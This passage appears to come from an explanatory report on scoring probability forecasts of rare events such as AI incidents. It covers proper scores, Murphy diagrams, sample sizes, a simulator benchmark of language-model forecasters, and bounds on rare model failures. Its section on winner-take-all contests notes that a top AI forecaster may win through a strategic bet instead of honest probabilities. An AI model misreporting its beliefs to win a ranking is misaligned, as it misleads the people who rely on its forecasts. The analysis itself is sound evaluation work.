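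In the example of 1,000 model releases, suppose a delay is a loss of 1 and a serious incident is a loss of 100, and assume for now that a delay always prevents the incident. The threshold for delaying a release is then a 1% chance of an incident. Forecaster X gives every release a 0.59% chance, so a developer who trusts X never delays and expects 5.9 incidents, for a loss of 590. Forecaster Y gives the 100 riskier releases a 5% chance and the rest 0.1%, so a developer who trusts Y delays only the riskier ones, for a loss of 100, and expects 0.9 incidents among the others, for a loss of 90. X and Y had the same hit rate, and Y's expected Brier score was only about 4% better, but trusting Y reduces the expected loss from 590 to 190.

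The saving depends on the price of a delay. With an incident still costing 100, the expected totals for the four forecasters are:

| Cost of a delay | Action threshold | X, base rate only | Y, tells the groups apart | Has the groups backwards | Rules incidents out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 590 |
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 300 | 120 | 770 | 590 |
| 1 | 1% | 590 | 190 | 1,400 | 590 |
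| 3 | 3% | 590 | 390 | 3,200 | 590 |
| 10 | 10% | 590 | 590 | 590 | 590 |

Y beats X only at thresholds between 0.1% and 5%, because only there do the two forecasts lead to different decisions. Below that range, where delays have very little downside, both developers delay everything, and above it, where delays have a large downside, neither delays anything. In the middle of the range, a developer would be better off ignoring the forecaster who has the groups backwards.

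If a delay prevents only half of the incidents, it is worth half as much, so the threshold for delaying doubles to 2%. Y's developer still delays the 100 riskier releases, but 2.5 of their 5 expected incidents happen anyway, and the total rises to 100 + 250 + 90 = 440. X's developer still expects a total of 590, so Y's advantage shrinks from 400 to 150. If a delay prevents only a fifth of incidents, the threshold reaches 5% and the advantage disappears. If it prevents only a tenth, a developer who still delayed those 100 releases would expect a total of 640, which is more than the 590 expected without any delays.

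### Proper scores as averages over decisions

A scorer rarely knows what every reader will do with a forecast, but can average over the possible decisions. If the loss is set at 1, a precaution with threshold t costs t. Regret is the reader's extra cost compared with that of someone who knew the outcome in advance.

Let the forecast be f. If the event doesn't happen, everyone with a threshold below f has taken a needless precaution and regrets t. If it does happen, everyone with a threshold above f has lost 1 when they could have spent t, so they regret 1 − t. Adding up the regret over all thresholds gives

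- ∫₀ᶠ t dt = f²/2 if the event doesn't happen
- ∫ᶠ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − f)²/2 if it does, with the integral running from f to 1

Doubling these gives the Brier score. If we multiply the regret at each threshold by 1/(t(1 − t)) before adding it up, the two sums become −ln(1 − f) and −ln f, which is the log score in natural logarithms. (Flores and colleagues' statement of the Brier result omits the factor of two, but this doesn't affect any ranking.)

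Schervish (1989), in *A general method for comparing probability assessors*, showed that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mixture of cost-loss decisions like these. Choosing a proper score therefore amounts to choosing the weights. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, showed how to tell from a score's weight function which decision thresholds it emphasizes, and how to build a score whose weight is concentrated around the threshold that matters. The "beta" scores in the earlier experiment on training forecasters belong to a family they introduced.

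The philosopher Levinstein explains the theorem from the point of view of someone who holds a belief and doesn't yet know which decisions will depend on it. Averaging the losses from the decisions the belief might lead to gives a proper score.

The weights explain much of how the Brier and log scores treat rare events. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so those below 1% get 1% of the weight. X and Y lead to different decisions only at thresholds between 0.1% and 5%, which get 4.9% of the weight, so Y's Brier advantage was small. The log score instead spreads its weight evenly over the log odds, so thresholds from 0.1% to 1% get slightly more weight in total than those from 10% to 50%. Under the Brier score, they get about a fortieth as much.

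Buja and colleagues note that the log score relies heavily on extreme probabilities, which has caused trouble when statisticians use it to fit simple models. A model can improve its log score by getting a few very small probabilities right while becoming less accurate at the threshold where people act.

The hit rate puts all its weight on a threshold of 50%. That would suit a developer for whom a delay is half as bad as an incident, or 50 in the example. Flores and colleagues show that judging a prostate cancer screening model by its hit rate treats erectile dysfunction, a possible side effect of treatment, as half as bad as death.

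Most researchers who report a hit rate probably didn't choose that ratio on purpose. Flores and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, which is another name for the hit rate. Fewer than 15% used a proper score such as the Brier or log score.

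### How to read the diagrams

A scorer can also show the result at every threshold instead of averaging across thresholds. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) calls the resulting graph a Murphy diagram, after Allan Murphy, who drew similar ones in the 1970s. It plots a curve of each forecaster's average regret against the threshold, and lower curves are better.

If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster is at least as good under every proper score. If the curves cross, which forecaster scores better depends on the weights. The area under a curve is half the Brier score. Some authors double the vertical scale so that the area equals the Brier score and the height at 50% equals the share of wrong top answers.

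The other two graphs compare the forecast with a simpler alternative. Murphy's relative-value diagram plots how much the forecast saves over the cheapest policy available to someone who knows only the base rate, as a share of what perfect foresight would save. Zero means the forecast saves nothing, and a negative value means that using it costs more than the base-rate policy. With a delay cost of 1, the base-rate policy is never to delay, which costs 590, while perfect foresight costs 5.9. Y saves 400, so its relative value is 400/584.1, or 68%. The forecaster who has the groups backwards scores −139%.

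Net benefit comes from medicine, where researchers plot it against the threshold t in decision curve analysis. It is the share of cases correctly acted on, minus t/(1 − t) times the share of cases that are false alarms. At a threshold of 1%, that factor is 1/99, so 99 needless delays cancel out one prevented incident. Y's forecasts lead to 5 useful delays and 95 needless ones per 1,000 releases, for a net benefit of 5 − 95/99, or 4.04. That is as good as preventing 4.04 incidents with no false alarms. Delaying everything has a net benefit of −4.14, and delaying nothing always has a net benefit of zero.

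Here are all three measures for the releases. Regret is in units of one incident's loss, and both it and net benefit are per 1,000 releases:

| Threshold | X's regret | Y's regret | Y's relative value | X's net benefit | Y's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% | 5.40 | 5.40 |
| 0.3% | 2.98 | 1.18 | 60% | 2.91 | 4.71 |
| 1% | 5.84 | 1.84 | 68% | 0 | 4.04 |
| 3% | 5.72 | 3.72 | 35% | 0 | 2.06 |
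| 10% | 5.31 | 5.31 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

At any one threshold, the three measures always agree on which of two forecasters is better because each rescales the same costs, but they make different things easy to see. Net benefit needs a comparison line because, without one, Y's 5.40 in the first row looks like Y's best result, even though delaying every release achieves the same.

Ehm and colleagues compared two sets of probabilities that the US economy was shrinking in the current quarter, one from a survey of professional forecasters and the other from a model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Over 186 quarters, the survey did better, with a lower curve at every threshold, although the difference was statistically clear only at low thresholds. The professionals did better partly because they could see news from within the quarter.

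The curves cross for two forecasts of solar flares. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues compared day-ahead forecasts of flares above a certain size, which occurred in about 30% of cases, in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2023). A forecast from Trinity College Dublin led to less regret than one from the Korean space weather agency at thresholds up to about 30%, but more at thresholds above 50%. The Korean forecast had the better (lower) Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193. The Dublin forecast had the better log score, because the Korean one received an infinite penalty for giving zero probability to an outcome that then occurred.

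These diagrams all assume that each decision is made independently of the others. The inspector who had time for only 100 releases, for example, has no threshold to apply. For such cases, Flores and colleagues recommend measures based only on the ranking, such as the share of all incidents that occur in the 100 releases with the highest forecasts.

### Averaging over a plausible range

Medical statisticians have criticized the Brier score for averaging over thresholds that no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues instead average regret only over a plausible range of thresholds, from a to b. To calculate this, they raise every forecast below a to a, lower every forecast above b to b, and compute the Brier score. They then subtract the Brier score that perfect forecasts would get after the same adjustment, and divide the difference by 2(b − a).

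Suppose people disagree about whether the loss from delaying a release is 0.3% or 3% of the loss from an incident, so the thresholds range from 0.3% to 3%. Averaged over this range, the expected regret per 1,000 releases is 5.65 incident losses for X, 2.45 for Y (57% lower), and 5.80 for the forecaster who rules incidents out. The score restricted to this range is proper but not strictly proper because it treats every forecast below 0.3% as 0.3%, so the forecaster who says zero scores almost as well as X.

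Flores and colleagues tried the method on four models that predict breast cancer. Doctors offer the preventive drug tamoxifen above a certain risk threshold, which different standards set at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The model that the researchers had tuned to a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. Between 1.66% and 3%, it was the best, with a restricted score about 18% lower than the rest. The result held when they moved those limits moderately. It comes from one dataset, but it shows that a model with a poor overall score can still be the right one for a particular decision.

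### Warnings of ever rarer events

Even a skilful warning system can cost more than it saves when events are very rare. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, works out when this happens. Let s be the base rate, H the share of events that had a warning (which Stephenson calls the hit rate), and F the share of non-events that had one. Over n cases, the expected total cost is

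nsL − ns(L − C)H + n(1 − s)CF.

For Y's forecasts in the main example, this is 590 − 495 + 95, or 190 again. The first term is the cost of never acting, so warnings are worthwhile only if the second term is larger than the third. Each warning costs C and each correct one saves L, so the number of warnings per incident must be less than H divided by C/L. Y's forecasts flag about 85% of incidents and the threshold C/L is 1%, so the limit is about 85 warnings per incident, and Y gives about 17.

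Stephenson then considers increasingly rare events. Forecasts usually detect a smaller share of events as the events become more extreme, so H falls towards zero. If C/L stays the same, the number of warnings worth giving per event falls too. At a threshold of 1%, a system that detects 0.5% of events should give at most one warning for every two events. As H approaches zero, warnings must become much rarer than events.

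This conclusion assumes that C/L doesn't shrink towards zero, which Stephenson justifies by noting that losses have an upper limit. For AI incidents, that limit may be very high. If one class of incident is ten times as rare as another but causes a hundred times the loss, and the precaution costs the same, the threshold falls faster than the base rate, so frequent warnings can still be worthwhile.

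The calculation also assumes that people want the lowest average cost, but a company may care more about surviving a bad year. Stephenson simulates a month of daily warnings for a hazard that strikes on one day in 30, with precautions that cost a tenth of the loss. The average monthly cost is lowest when about 8% of the safe days have a false alarm, but the cost exceeded in only 1% of months is lowest when about 23% do. Each false alarm adds a small cost but makes the monthly total more predictable, so someone who fears the worst case should accept more of them.

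### A score for very small probabilities

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, chose their weights for probabilities far below anything discussed so far. They were comparing methods for estimating how often a small language model produces a particular output, where the true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Their Shifted-Power Bregman loss uses the weight function

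w(t) = 1/(t + ε)^α.

For a true probability q and an estimate p, the loss is the integral from q to p of (t − q)w(t). If p is too high, someone whose threshold t lies between q and p gives up t to avoid an expected loss of only q, a net loss of t − q. If p is too low, someone whose threshold lies between p and q fails to take a worthwhile precaution, and the integral is again positive.

The exponent α controls how steeply the weight rises towards zero, and therefore how the loss treats underestimates. With ε at zero, we can calculate how the penalty for an estimate ten times too low compares with that for one ten times too high:

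| α | Equivalent score | Penalty for a tenfold underestimate, relative to a tenfold overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brier | 0.01 |
| 1 | Log score, at small probabilities | 0.21 |
| 1.5 | | 1 |
| 2 | Itakura-Saito loss, used in earlier work | 4.8 |
| 3 | | 100 |

This explains why the log score, for a true risk of 1%, penalized a forecast of 10% more than one of 0.1%. The log score's weight rises as 1/t near zero, but it would have to rise as 1/t^1.5 to penalize the two errors equally.

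The small constant ε caps the weight at 1/ε^α. Without this cap, the weight would grow without limit near zero, and an estimate of exactly zero would have an infinite loss for any α of 1 or more. Parulekar and Liu set ε at 3.5 × 10⁻¹² for α = 1.5, far below the smallest true probability in their test, so it barely affects estimates other than zero. The penalty for an estimate of zero still depends on which ε they choose. When they varied ε by a factor of 10,000, the ranking of the two leading methods mostly held, but the losses of methods that often returned zero changed greatly.

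A third setting, γ, controls how much the rarest cases count in the overall average. At γ = 0, being wrong by a factor of ten counts about the same whether the true probability is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. At γ = 1, a case that is ten times as rare counts ten times as much. This weight depends on the true probability, not on the estimate or the outcome, so it doesn't reward exaggeration. For the same reason, γ can be used only in tests where somebody knows the true probabilities.

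Changing α was enough to reverse the ranking of the two leading methods, called GA-AMLS and QLD. Lower is better:

| Language model tested | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 | QLD, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 17.3 | 67.3 | 670 | 7.9 |
| 2 layers | 50.8 | 53.7 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| 4 layers | 27.6 | 47.0 | 4,547 | 857 |

QLD tends to overestimate. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average but sometimes underestimates by a factor of thousands, and these errors account for most of its score when α is 2. Its advantage at α = 1.5 is less certain than it appears in the table, because the "true" probabilities were also estimates, and the rarest was based on only about four occurrences in 4.3 billion runs. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable cases, GA-AMLS no longer scored best on all three models.

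For audits of catastrophic risk, they suggest an α between 3 and 6. The upper end seems too high. At α = 6, a tenfold underestimate is penalised about 350,000 times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate. The true probability would still get the best score, but since every practical method makes errors, the top-scoring method would almost always be one that overestimates, even if its estimates were too inflated to show which risks should take priority.

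### Objections

The rule needs only the ratio of C to L, and a rough range is often enough. The most common complaint is that nobody agrees on the values of C and L. Developers and their critics may value a month's delay very differently, and some people object to putting any price on a death. But Y does at least as well as X at every threshold, so even two people who disagree completely about these values should prefer Y. Such disagreement matters only when the forecasters' curves cross within the disputed range. Refusing to name a ratio doesn't avoid the problem, because the hit rate and the Brier score each have one set of weights built in.

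Using a single threshold is a mistake even if everyone agrees on which one. At a threshold of 1%, forecasts of 1.1% and 99% lead to the same decision and get the same score. In the table of costs, X and the forecaster who rules incidents out both have a cost of 590 at that threshold, and only thresholds below 0.59% separate them. Costs also change, and a forecast made today may later inform a different decision. Using a range of thresholds reduces these problems, and reporting a strictly proper score beside it, such as the log score, captures differences between forecasts outside that range.

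A more worrying objection is that whoever sets the weights can choose the winner. The rankings of the flare forecasts, the cancer models and the two estimation methods all changed when the weights did. A company scoring its own forecasters after an incident could try different ranges of C/L until it found one that made them look good. The best protection is to fix the range before any outcomes are known, and Ehm and colleagues argue that anyone who pays forecasters by their scores should tell them the scoring function. For AI incidents, a scorer could list the precautions that the forecasts will inform, such as extra testing or a delayed release, and publish a low and a high estimate of C/L for each. Someone whose forecasts aren't being scored should set those estimates. Publishing the full Murphy diagram as well would let readers check whether a different range would change the winner.

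Very large losses can also dominate the score. If 999 questions each concern a loss of 100 and one concerns a loss of a million, that one question accounts for 91% of the total at stake. Large losses can even make skill irrelevant to the score. Suppose each incident in the example caused a loss of a billion and a delay still caused a loss of 1. The threshold for delaying a release would be one in a billion, so X, Y and the forecaster who had the groups backwards would all lead a developer to delay every release. The score would penalize only the forecaster who said zero.

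Measuring regret as a share of the loss, as Murphy diagrams do, stops one question from dominating the average, but the scorer should then report the highest-stakes questions separately. The other problem usually comes from pairing a huge loss with a small precaution that may not prevent it. A month's delay might stop a faulty product from reaching customers, but preventing a catastrophe might require abandoning the model or rebuilding its security. Using the cost of an effective precaution raises the threshold, often to a level where distinguishing a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk matters again.

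## How many forecasts it takes to measure skill at rare events

A forecaster who can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk has the better expected score under any strictly proper rule. But an expected score is an average over all possible outcomes, and a scorer sees only one of them. Suppose developers release 100 models instead of 1,000. Ten have a 5% risk of a serious incident, and the other 90 have a 0.1% risk. There is a 60% chance that none of the ten causes an incident. In that case, forecaster X, who knows only the base rate, does better on both the Brier score and the log score than forecaster Y, who knows which ten are riskier.

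Even with all 1,000 releases, X beats Y 12% of the time on the Brier score and 2% of the time on the log score. Both scores are working correctly in these cases, but there are too few incidents to reveal Y's knowledge reliably.

### The calculation

Take a set of independent questions, each about an event with a true probability of 1%. Forecaster A says 1% every time and forecaster B says 0.1%. On the log score, B's penalty is 3.322 bits larger than A's if the event happens and 0.0131 bits smaller if it doesn't. A's average lead per question is therefore

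0.01 × 3.322 − 0.99 × 0.0131 = 0.0203 bits.

The standard deviation of the lead on one question is the distance between its two possible values, 3.335 bits, times √(0.01 × 0.99), which comes to 0.332 bits. Averaging over n questions divides this by √n to give the standard error. A's expected lead is two standard errors when

n = (2 × 0.332 / 0.0203)² ≈ 1,070.

On the Brier score, A's average lead is 0.000081 and the standard deviation is 0.00179, so the same calculation gives about 1,960 questions. With this many questions, A's observed lead has only about an even chance of exceeding two standard errors. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly twice as many questions.

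The scores need different numbers of questions because their break-even points differ. A and B each repeat one number, so the ranking depends only on how often the event happens. A wins on the log score if it happens in more than 0.39% of cases, and on the Brier score if it happens in more than 0.55%. When the true rate is 1%, bad luck is less likely to push the observed rate below 0.39%. For overestimates, the advantage goes to the Brier score:

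| True probability | Wrong forecast | Questions needed, log score | Questions needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,070 | 1,960 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 5,110 | 6,340 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,010 | 1,580 |
| 1% | 5% | 180 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 10,800 | 19,700 |

However rare an event is, detecting a tenfold underestimate of its probability takes enough questions to expect about 11 events with the log score, or 20 with the Brier score. For a risk of one in a million, that means about 11 million questions with the log score. With the Brier score, X and Y are harder to tell apart than A and B because X's and Y's forecasts differ most on only a tenth of the releases. Separating X from Y by two standard errors takes about 1,200 releases with the log score and 3,200 with the Brier score.

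### When there are only ten or twenty events

The rule of two standard errors assumes that the average lead follows a normal distribution. This is only roughly true when 1,070 questions produce about 11 events and each event moves the total by 3.3 bits, because the real distribution is lopsided and has gaps between its possible values. The error is small in this example. B finishes ahead 1.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% under a normal distribution.

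Worse, the scorer doesn't know the true probability and has to estimate the standard error from the same few events. After 100 questions, there is a 37% chance that no event has happened. B then leads by exactly 0.0131 bits on every question, so the estimated standard error is zero and B's lead would look certain in a standard test. An exact 95% confidence interval for the event's probability avoids this mistake. With no events in 100 questions, it runs from zero to 3.6%, which includes both forecasts.

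*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* uses exact intervals of this kind to find out how often a score can pick a winner. It divides the area to be forecast into 10,000 cells and compares a forecast of a 0.1% chance of an earthquake in each cell with a forecast of a third of that. The figure of 0.1% is close to one that seismologists had estimated for the area around L'Aquila in the days before the 2009 earthquake. The study declares a winner only if the interval for the expected difference in scores excludes zero:

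| True probability | Score | No winner | Correct winner | Wrong winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Brier | 79% | 21% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | Log | 70% | 30% | 0.05% |
| 0.033% | Brier | 85% | 15% | under 0.01% |
| 0.033% | Log | 85% | 15% | under 0.01% |

In ten thousand cells, the expected number of earthquakes is only ten at the higher probability and three at the lower. With the Brier score, the comparison is undecided if anywhere from 2 to 12 earthquakes occur. If the true probability is 0.1%, the two-standard-error calculation gives a required sample of about 26,000 cells with the log score and 36,000 with the Brier score.

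The study also tested the normal approximation on a realistic forecast for Italy, with 8,993 cells whose probabilities varied. For the log score, the 95% intervals contained the true difference between 88% and 96% of the time, depending on the forecasts compared. The study judged this usable but rejected the approximation for the Brier score, whose intervals were sometimes much too narrow and sometimes too wide.

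Before looking at any outcomes, a scorer should check whether the expected amount of data could show which of two forecasters is better. The scorer can simulate this by assuming that one forecaster's probabilities are correct, generating thousands of random sets of outcomes from them, and counting how often that forecaster wins by a clear margin. The scorer then repeats the exercise assuming that the other forecaster is correct. If the correct forecaster seldom wins clearly, the scorer needs more questions, or should plan to report that the data can't show which forecaster is better. That is a valid result, and it is more informative than a ranking that the next incident could reverse.

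### Questions that share a cause

All of these sample sizes assume independent questions. Earthquakes come in clusters, and AI incidents may too, because many products use the same underlying model or the same software library. If the score differences on every pair of questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry as much information about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

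Even a small correlation between questions greatly reduces the information a large set of them provides. Suppose a flaw in widely used software raises the risk on every question to 5% in one year out of ten, and the risk is 0.56% in other years, so the long-run average is 1%. The correlation between any two questions in the same year is then only 0.018, but 1,000 questions from one year provide about as much information as 53 independent ones. Adding more questions from that year could never raise that figure above 56.

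Spreading the questions over time helps far more than adding questions. If the years are independent, 100 questions in each of ten years give about as much information as 360 independent questions. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods, and say that both the forecast date and the resolution date must change between periods. Otherwise one event, such as the 2024 US presidential election, could influence the answers in every period.

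### Contests that reward only the winner

Small samples also give forecasters a reason to gamble when a prize goes to whoever finishes first. In a contest on 20 independent risks of 1% each, someone who says 0% every time has a worse expected score than someone who honestly says 1%, but still beats them 82% of the time, because that is the chance that none of the events happens.

Sempere and Lawsen showed in 2021 that contests can reward this behaviour even when the questions are unrelated. Paleka and colleagues, who cite their work, quote the winner of a 2022 contest as saying, "I tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". The winner also preferred answers that few competitors had given, because a correct answer helps less in a contest when many others share it.

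Gambling is even more attractive when the outcomes share a cause. Paleka and colleagues imagine a hidden fair coin that decides whether every coin in a series will land heads two thirds of the time or one third. An honest forecaster doesn't know which, so they say 50% for every flip and get a penalty of 1 bit each time. One gambler always says two thirds, and another always says one third. The gambler who is right has an expected penalty of 0.918 bits per flip, and the other has 1.252. Each gambler's average over the two possible results of the hidden coin is 1.085 bits, which is worse than the honest forecaster's penalty. But as the number of flips grows, it becomes almost certain that one of the gamblers will beat the honest forecaster.

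For the same reason, the top scorer among many AI forecasters may rank first because of a lucky bet on one big event. That would be easy to miss, because the bet would have raised its scores on dozens of questions.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, proved that honest reporting isn't always a forecaster's best strategy in a long contest with independent questions, although many organizers have assumed it is. They studied contests in which the best total Brier score wins, with one forecaster who knows the true probabilities and others who know nothing and believe each probability is 50%. With a single question and one rival, the rival should report 0% or 100% at random. If the true probability is 1%, the informed forecaster should report 0%, and wins 74.5% of the time.

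With many questions, the informed forecaster has the opposite incentive. If the rivals report roughly honestly, someone who knows that the true chances are 90% is more likely to win a contest of 32 or more questions by saying 70%. This lowers the expected score but also makes it less variable, which helps a forecaster who already expects to be ahead. The incentive doesn't fade as questions are added. Monroe and colleagues also found that two forecasters will be roughly honest if each is unsure what the other will report and neither expects to be far ahead. So a contest may work tolerably between close rivals but still distort the forecasts of the weakest and strongest entrants.

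Researchers have designed contests that reward honesty, such as Event Lotteries Forecasting, but Monroe and colleagues say organizers rarely use them. A simpler solution is to pay each forecaster in proportion to their proper score, so that their pay doesn't depend on anyone else's forecasts.

Scores that compare forecasters with one another can favour inaccurate forecasts even without a prize. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* examined the parimutuel gambling score, which earthquake researchers have used to rank models by treating their probabilities as bets against each other. If the true risk is 0.1% and a forecaster bets against a reference forecast of 0.5%, the forecaster does best by reporting zero. In the test with 10,000 cells, ranking forecasts by their winnings against that reference favoured the forecast that was three times too low in 33% of cases and almost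 never favoured the accurate one.

### Running the same world a thousand times

A simulation can remove much of the luck, because it can replay the same situation with different random events. Lee and colleagues built ForecastBench-Sim on this idea. They run a simulated world to a chosen moment, save its state, and give the models being tested only a written report of that state and the questions. They then continue the world 1,000 times from the saved state and use the share of continuations in which an event happens as its true probability.

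Each forecast can then receive an excess score without waiting for a rare event to happen. The excess is the forecast's expected penalty minus the expected penalty for forecasting the true probability. If an event happens in 10 of 1,000 continuations, a forecast of 0.1% has an excess of 0.020 bits on that question alone. Detecting the same difference from real outcomes would take over a thousand questions.

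Their test of rare events used the city-building game Micropolis. They ran 15 cities without a player, saved each at game years 20 and 30, and asked 25 yes-or-no questions about each of four later dates, making 3,000 questions. Tail questions were those with an estimated probability above zero and no higher than 5%, and there were 940 of them. Lee and colleagues also asked 300 tail questions about FreeCiv, drawn from eight games that they had paused at turn 60. They used the same 24 language models for both:

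| | City simulator | Strategy game |
|---|---|---|
| Tail questions | 940 | 300 |
| Average true probability | 1.5% | 2% |
| Average forecast, lowest and highest model | 5% to 30% | 13% to 34% |
| Excess log score of a constant 5% | 0.035 bits | 0.030 bits |
| Excess log score of the best model | 0.048 (GPT-5.5) | 0.151 (Claude Sonnet 5) |
| Excess log score of the base rate | 0.124 bits | 0.268 bits |
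| Models that beat the base rate | 16 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Models that beat a constant 5% | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Every model overestimated the rare events on average. A forecast of 7% for a 1.5% risk has an excess of 0.048 bits, the same as the best model's average in the city simulator. More capable models did better in the simulator, with a correlation of 0.75 between capability and the tail score. That correlation stayed between 0.66 and 0.81 when Lee and colleagues allowed for all 940 questions coming from 15 cities. In the strategy game the correlation was 0.34, which could be chance with 24 models.

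A constant 5% forecast has an unfair advantage over the models it beat, because only someone who had seen the true probabilities would know that every question in the set had a probability of 5% or below. The models received these questions mixed with others whose answers ranged from nearly impossible to nearly certain. The base rate, which is the average probability of the same kind of event by the same date in the other cities or games, is a fairer comparison because it uses no such knowledge.

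Choosing questions by their true probability also explains part of the overestimation. In the strategy game, the base rate averaged 17% on the tail questions, about eight times too high, because events that were rare in one game were often common in the others. The models' forecasts averaged 21%, so much of their error could come from a lack of information about what made these particular games unusual, rather than from a general tendency to overestimate small risks.

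The models' other answers in the strategy game support this reading. On questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, the true average was 50% but the models' forecasts averaged 31%, so they gave too little probability to common events and too much to rare ones. Their forecasts on these questions correlated only weakly with the true probabilities (0.19).

In the strategy game, the nine models that beat the base rate on tail questions were the nine that gave the lowest probabilities overall. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first of 24 on tail questions but 22nd on middle-range questions, and GPT-5 Nano ranked 2nd and 23rd. Gemini 3 Flash ranked first on the middle range and 18th on the tail. A test of only tail questions would have rewarded models for giving low probabilities to everything. A safer test also asks about common events and requires good scores on both.

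The city simulator gives better evidence of real skill. On its tail questions, GPT-5.5 ranked first and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked third. On the middle range, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first and GPT-5.5 ranked fourth.

A thousand continuations are enough to study risks of around 1%, but not much smaller ones. If an event's true probability is 1%, the estimate is typically off by about 0.3 percentage points. If it is 0.1%, the event has a 37% chance of never appearing. Lee and colleagues left questions whose event never appeared out of the tail set, which removed 826 of the 3,000 questions in the city simulator. Such an event could still have a probability of up to about 0.3%, so the benchmark can't measure whether a model distinguishes one in 1,000 from one in 10,000. More continuations would help, and the city simulator can run 1,000 in less than two minutes on one processor core.

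The models also have less information than the simulator. The true probability depends on everything in the saved state, but the report on a strategy game, for instance, contains no map. Some of the excess score may therefore be unavoidable. In the epidemic simulator, though, at least some of it was avoidable, because a textbook formula that used only numbers printed in the report predicted infections better than 17 of the 24 models did.

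Lee and colleagues note that the size of the overestimate depends on how they ask the question. In the city simulator, they told each model that it was an expert superforecaster and would be judged by the Brier score, but they scored the tail questions with the log score. An honest probability is the best answer under both rules, but they haven't tested whether naming the log score would change the answers. They also asked 50 questions at a time and mostly used the lowest reasoning level each model allowed. More reasoning may not help much. When they raised the level for seven models on 200 middle-range questions from the strategy game, five improved, but all seven still scored worse than always answering 50%.

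There is little evidence yet on whether skill at rare events in a simulator carries over to the real world. The models' overall ranking on the benchmark has a correlation of 0.90 with the real-world leaderboard Metaculus' FutureEval and 0.86 with another, Prophet Arena, but only 0.37 with ForecastBench. Those overall rankings combine rare events with many other kinds of question. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for general capability, all three relationships became too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers suggest training forecasters on simulated worlds, which can supply as many rare events as a developer wants, but have not yet tested whether that would improve forecasts of real ones.

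## Measuring what a model rarely does

Testers can rerun a language model from the same starting point as many times as their budget allows, just as Lee and colleagues reran their simulated worlds, so they can measure a rare failure without waiting for it to happen in public. A company that asks whether its chatbot leaks private data could be asking about the chatbot's most likely reply to a query, the chance of a leak when someone sends that query once, or the chance of at least one leak among all the queries users will send in a year. The most likely reply can be safe even when a leak within the year is almost certain.

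If query number i has a probability pᵢ of a bad output, the chance that n independent queries produce at least one is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

and the expected number of bad outputs is the sum of the probabilities. For a model that fails once in 10,000 uses, with the same risk on every use:

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
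| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | almost 100% |

A tester who looked only at the most likely output would see a safe reply in every row.

The last two columns are easy to confuse. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That averages one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%. In a footnote, they treat the two numbers as equal.

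### When a test shows no failures

If a model fails on 1 in 10,000 queries, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of showing no failures. The developer may then release the model, and a million uses will produce about 100 failures.

A test with no failures still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate is p, the chance of n queries in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For 1,000 queries, that is 0.3%. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. (The two-sided interval used earlier for forecasters would give 0.37%.) But a rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures in a million uses.

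Showing with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 test queries without a failure. A model just below that limit would pass this test only about 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a model would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 280,000. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one failure is expected after release takes three times as many failure-free test queries as the model will have uses, which is impossible for a popular chatbot.

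Recording the failure rate as zero would also be a mistake. Someone who starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and then sees no failures in 1,000 queries, would put the chance of failure on the next query at 1 in 1,002. That starting assumption is hard to defend for a model with safety training, because it gives only a 1% chance that the rate is below 1%. But any sensible starting assumption gives an estimate above zero.

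All of this assumes that the test queries are independent draws from the queries that users will send. Suppose users choose among 10,000 different queries. One model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each query, while another always fails on one query and never on the rest. Their average failure rates are the same, and testing 1,000 different queries would reveal a failure in either model about 10% of the time. If the tester instead sends 100 queries ten times each, the chance of finding a failure stays at about 10% for the first model but drops to 1% for the second. Repeating a query doesn't help find failures of the second kind, so the 1,000 draws are only as informative as 100, and finding no failures limits the share of bad queries to about 3%.

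Mistakes in judging the outputs weaken the limit further. If the judge, often another language model, detects only half of the failures, the limit for 1,000 clean queries doubles to 0.6%.

### Models that seemed to have forgotten

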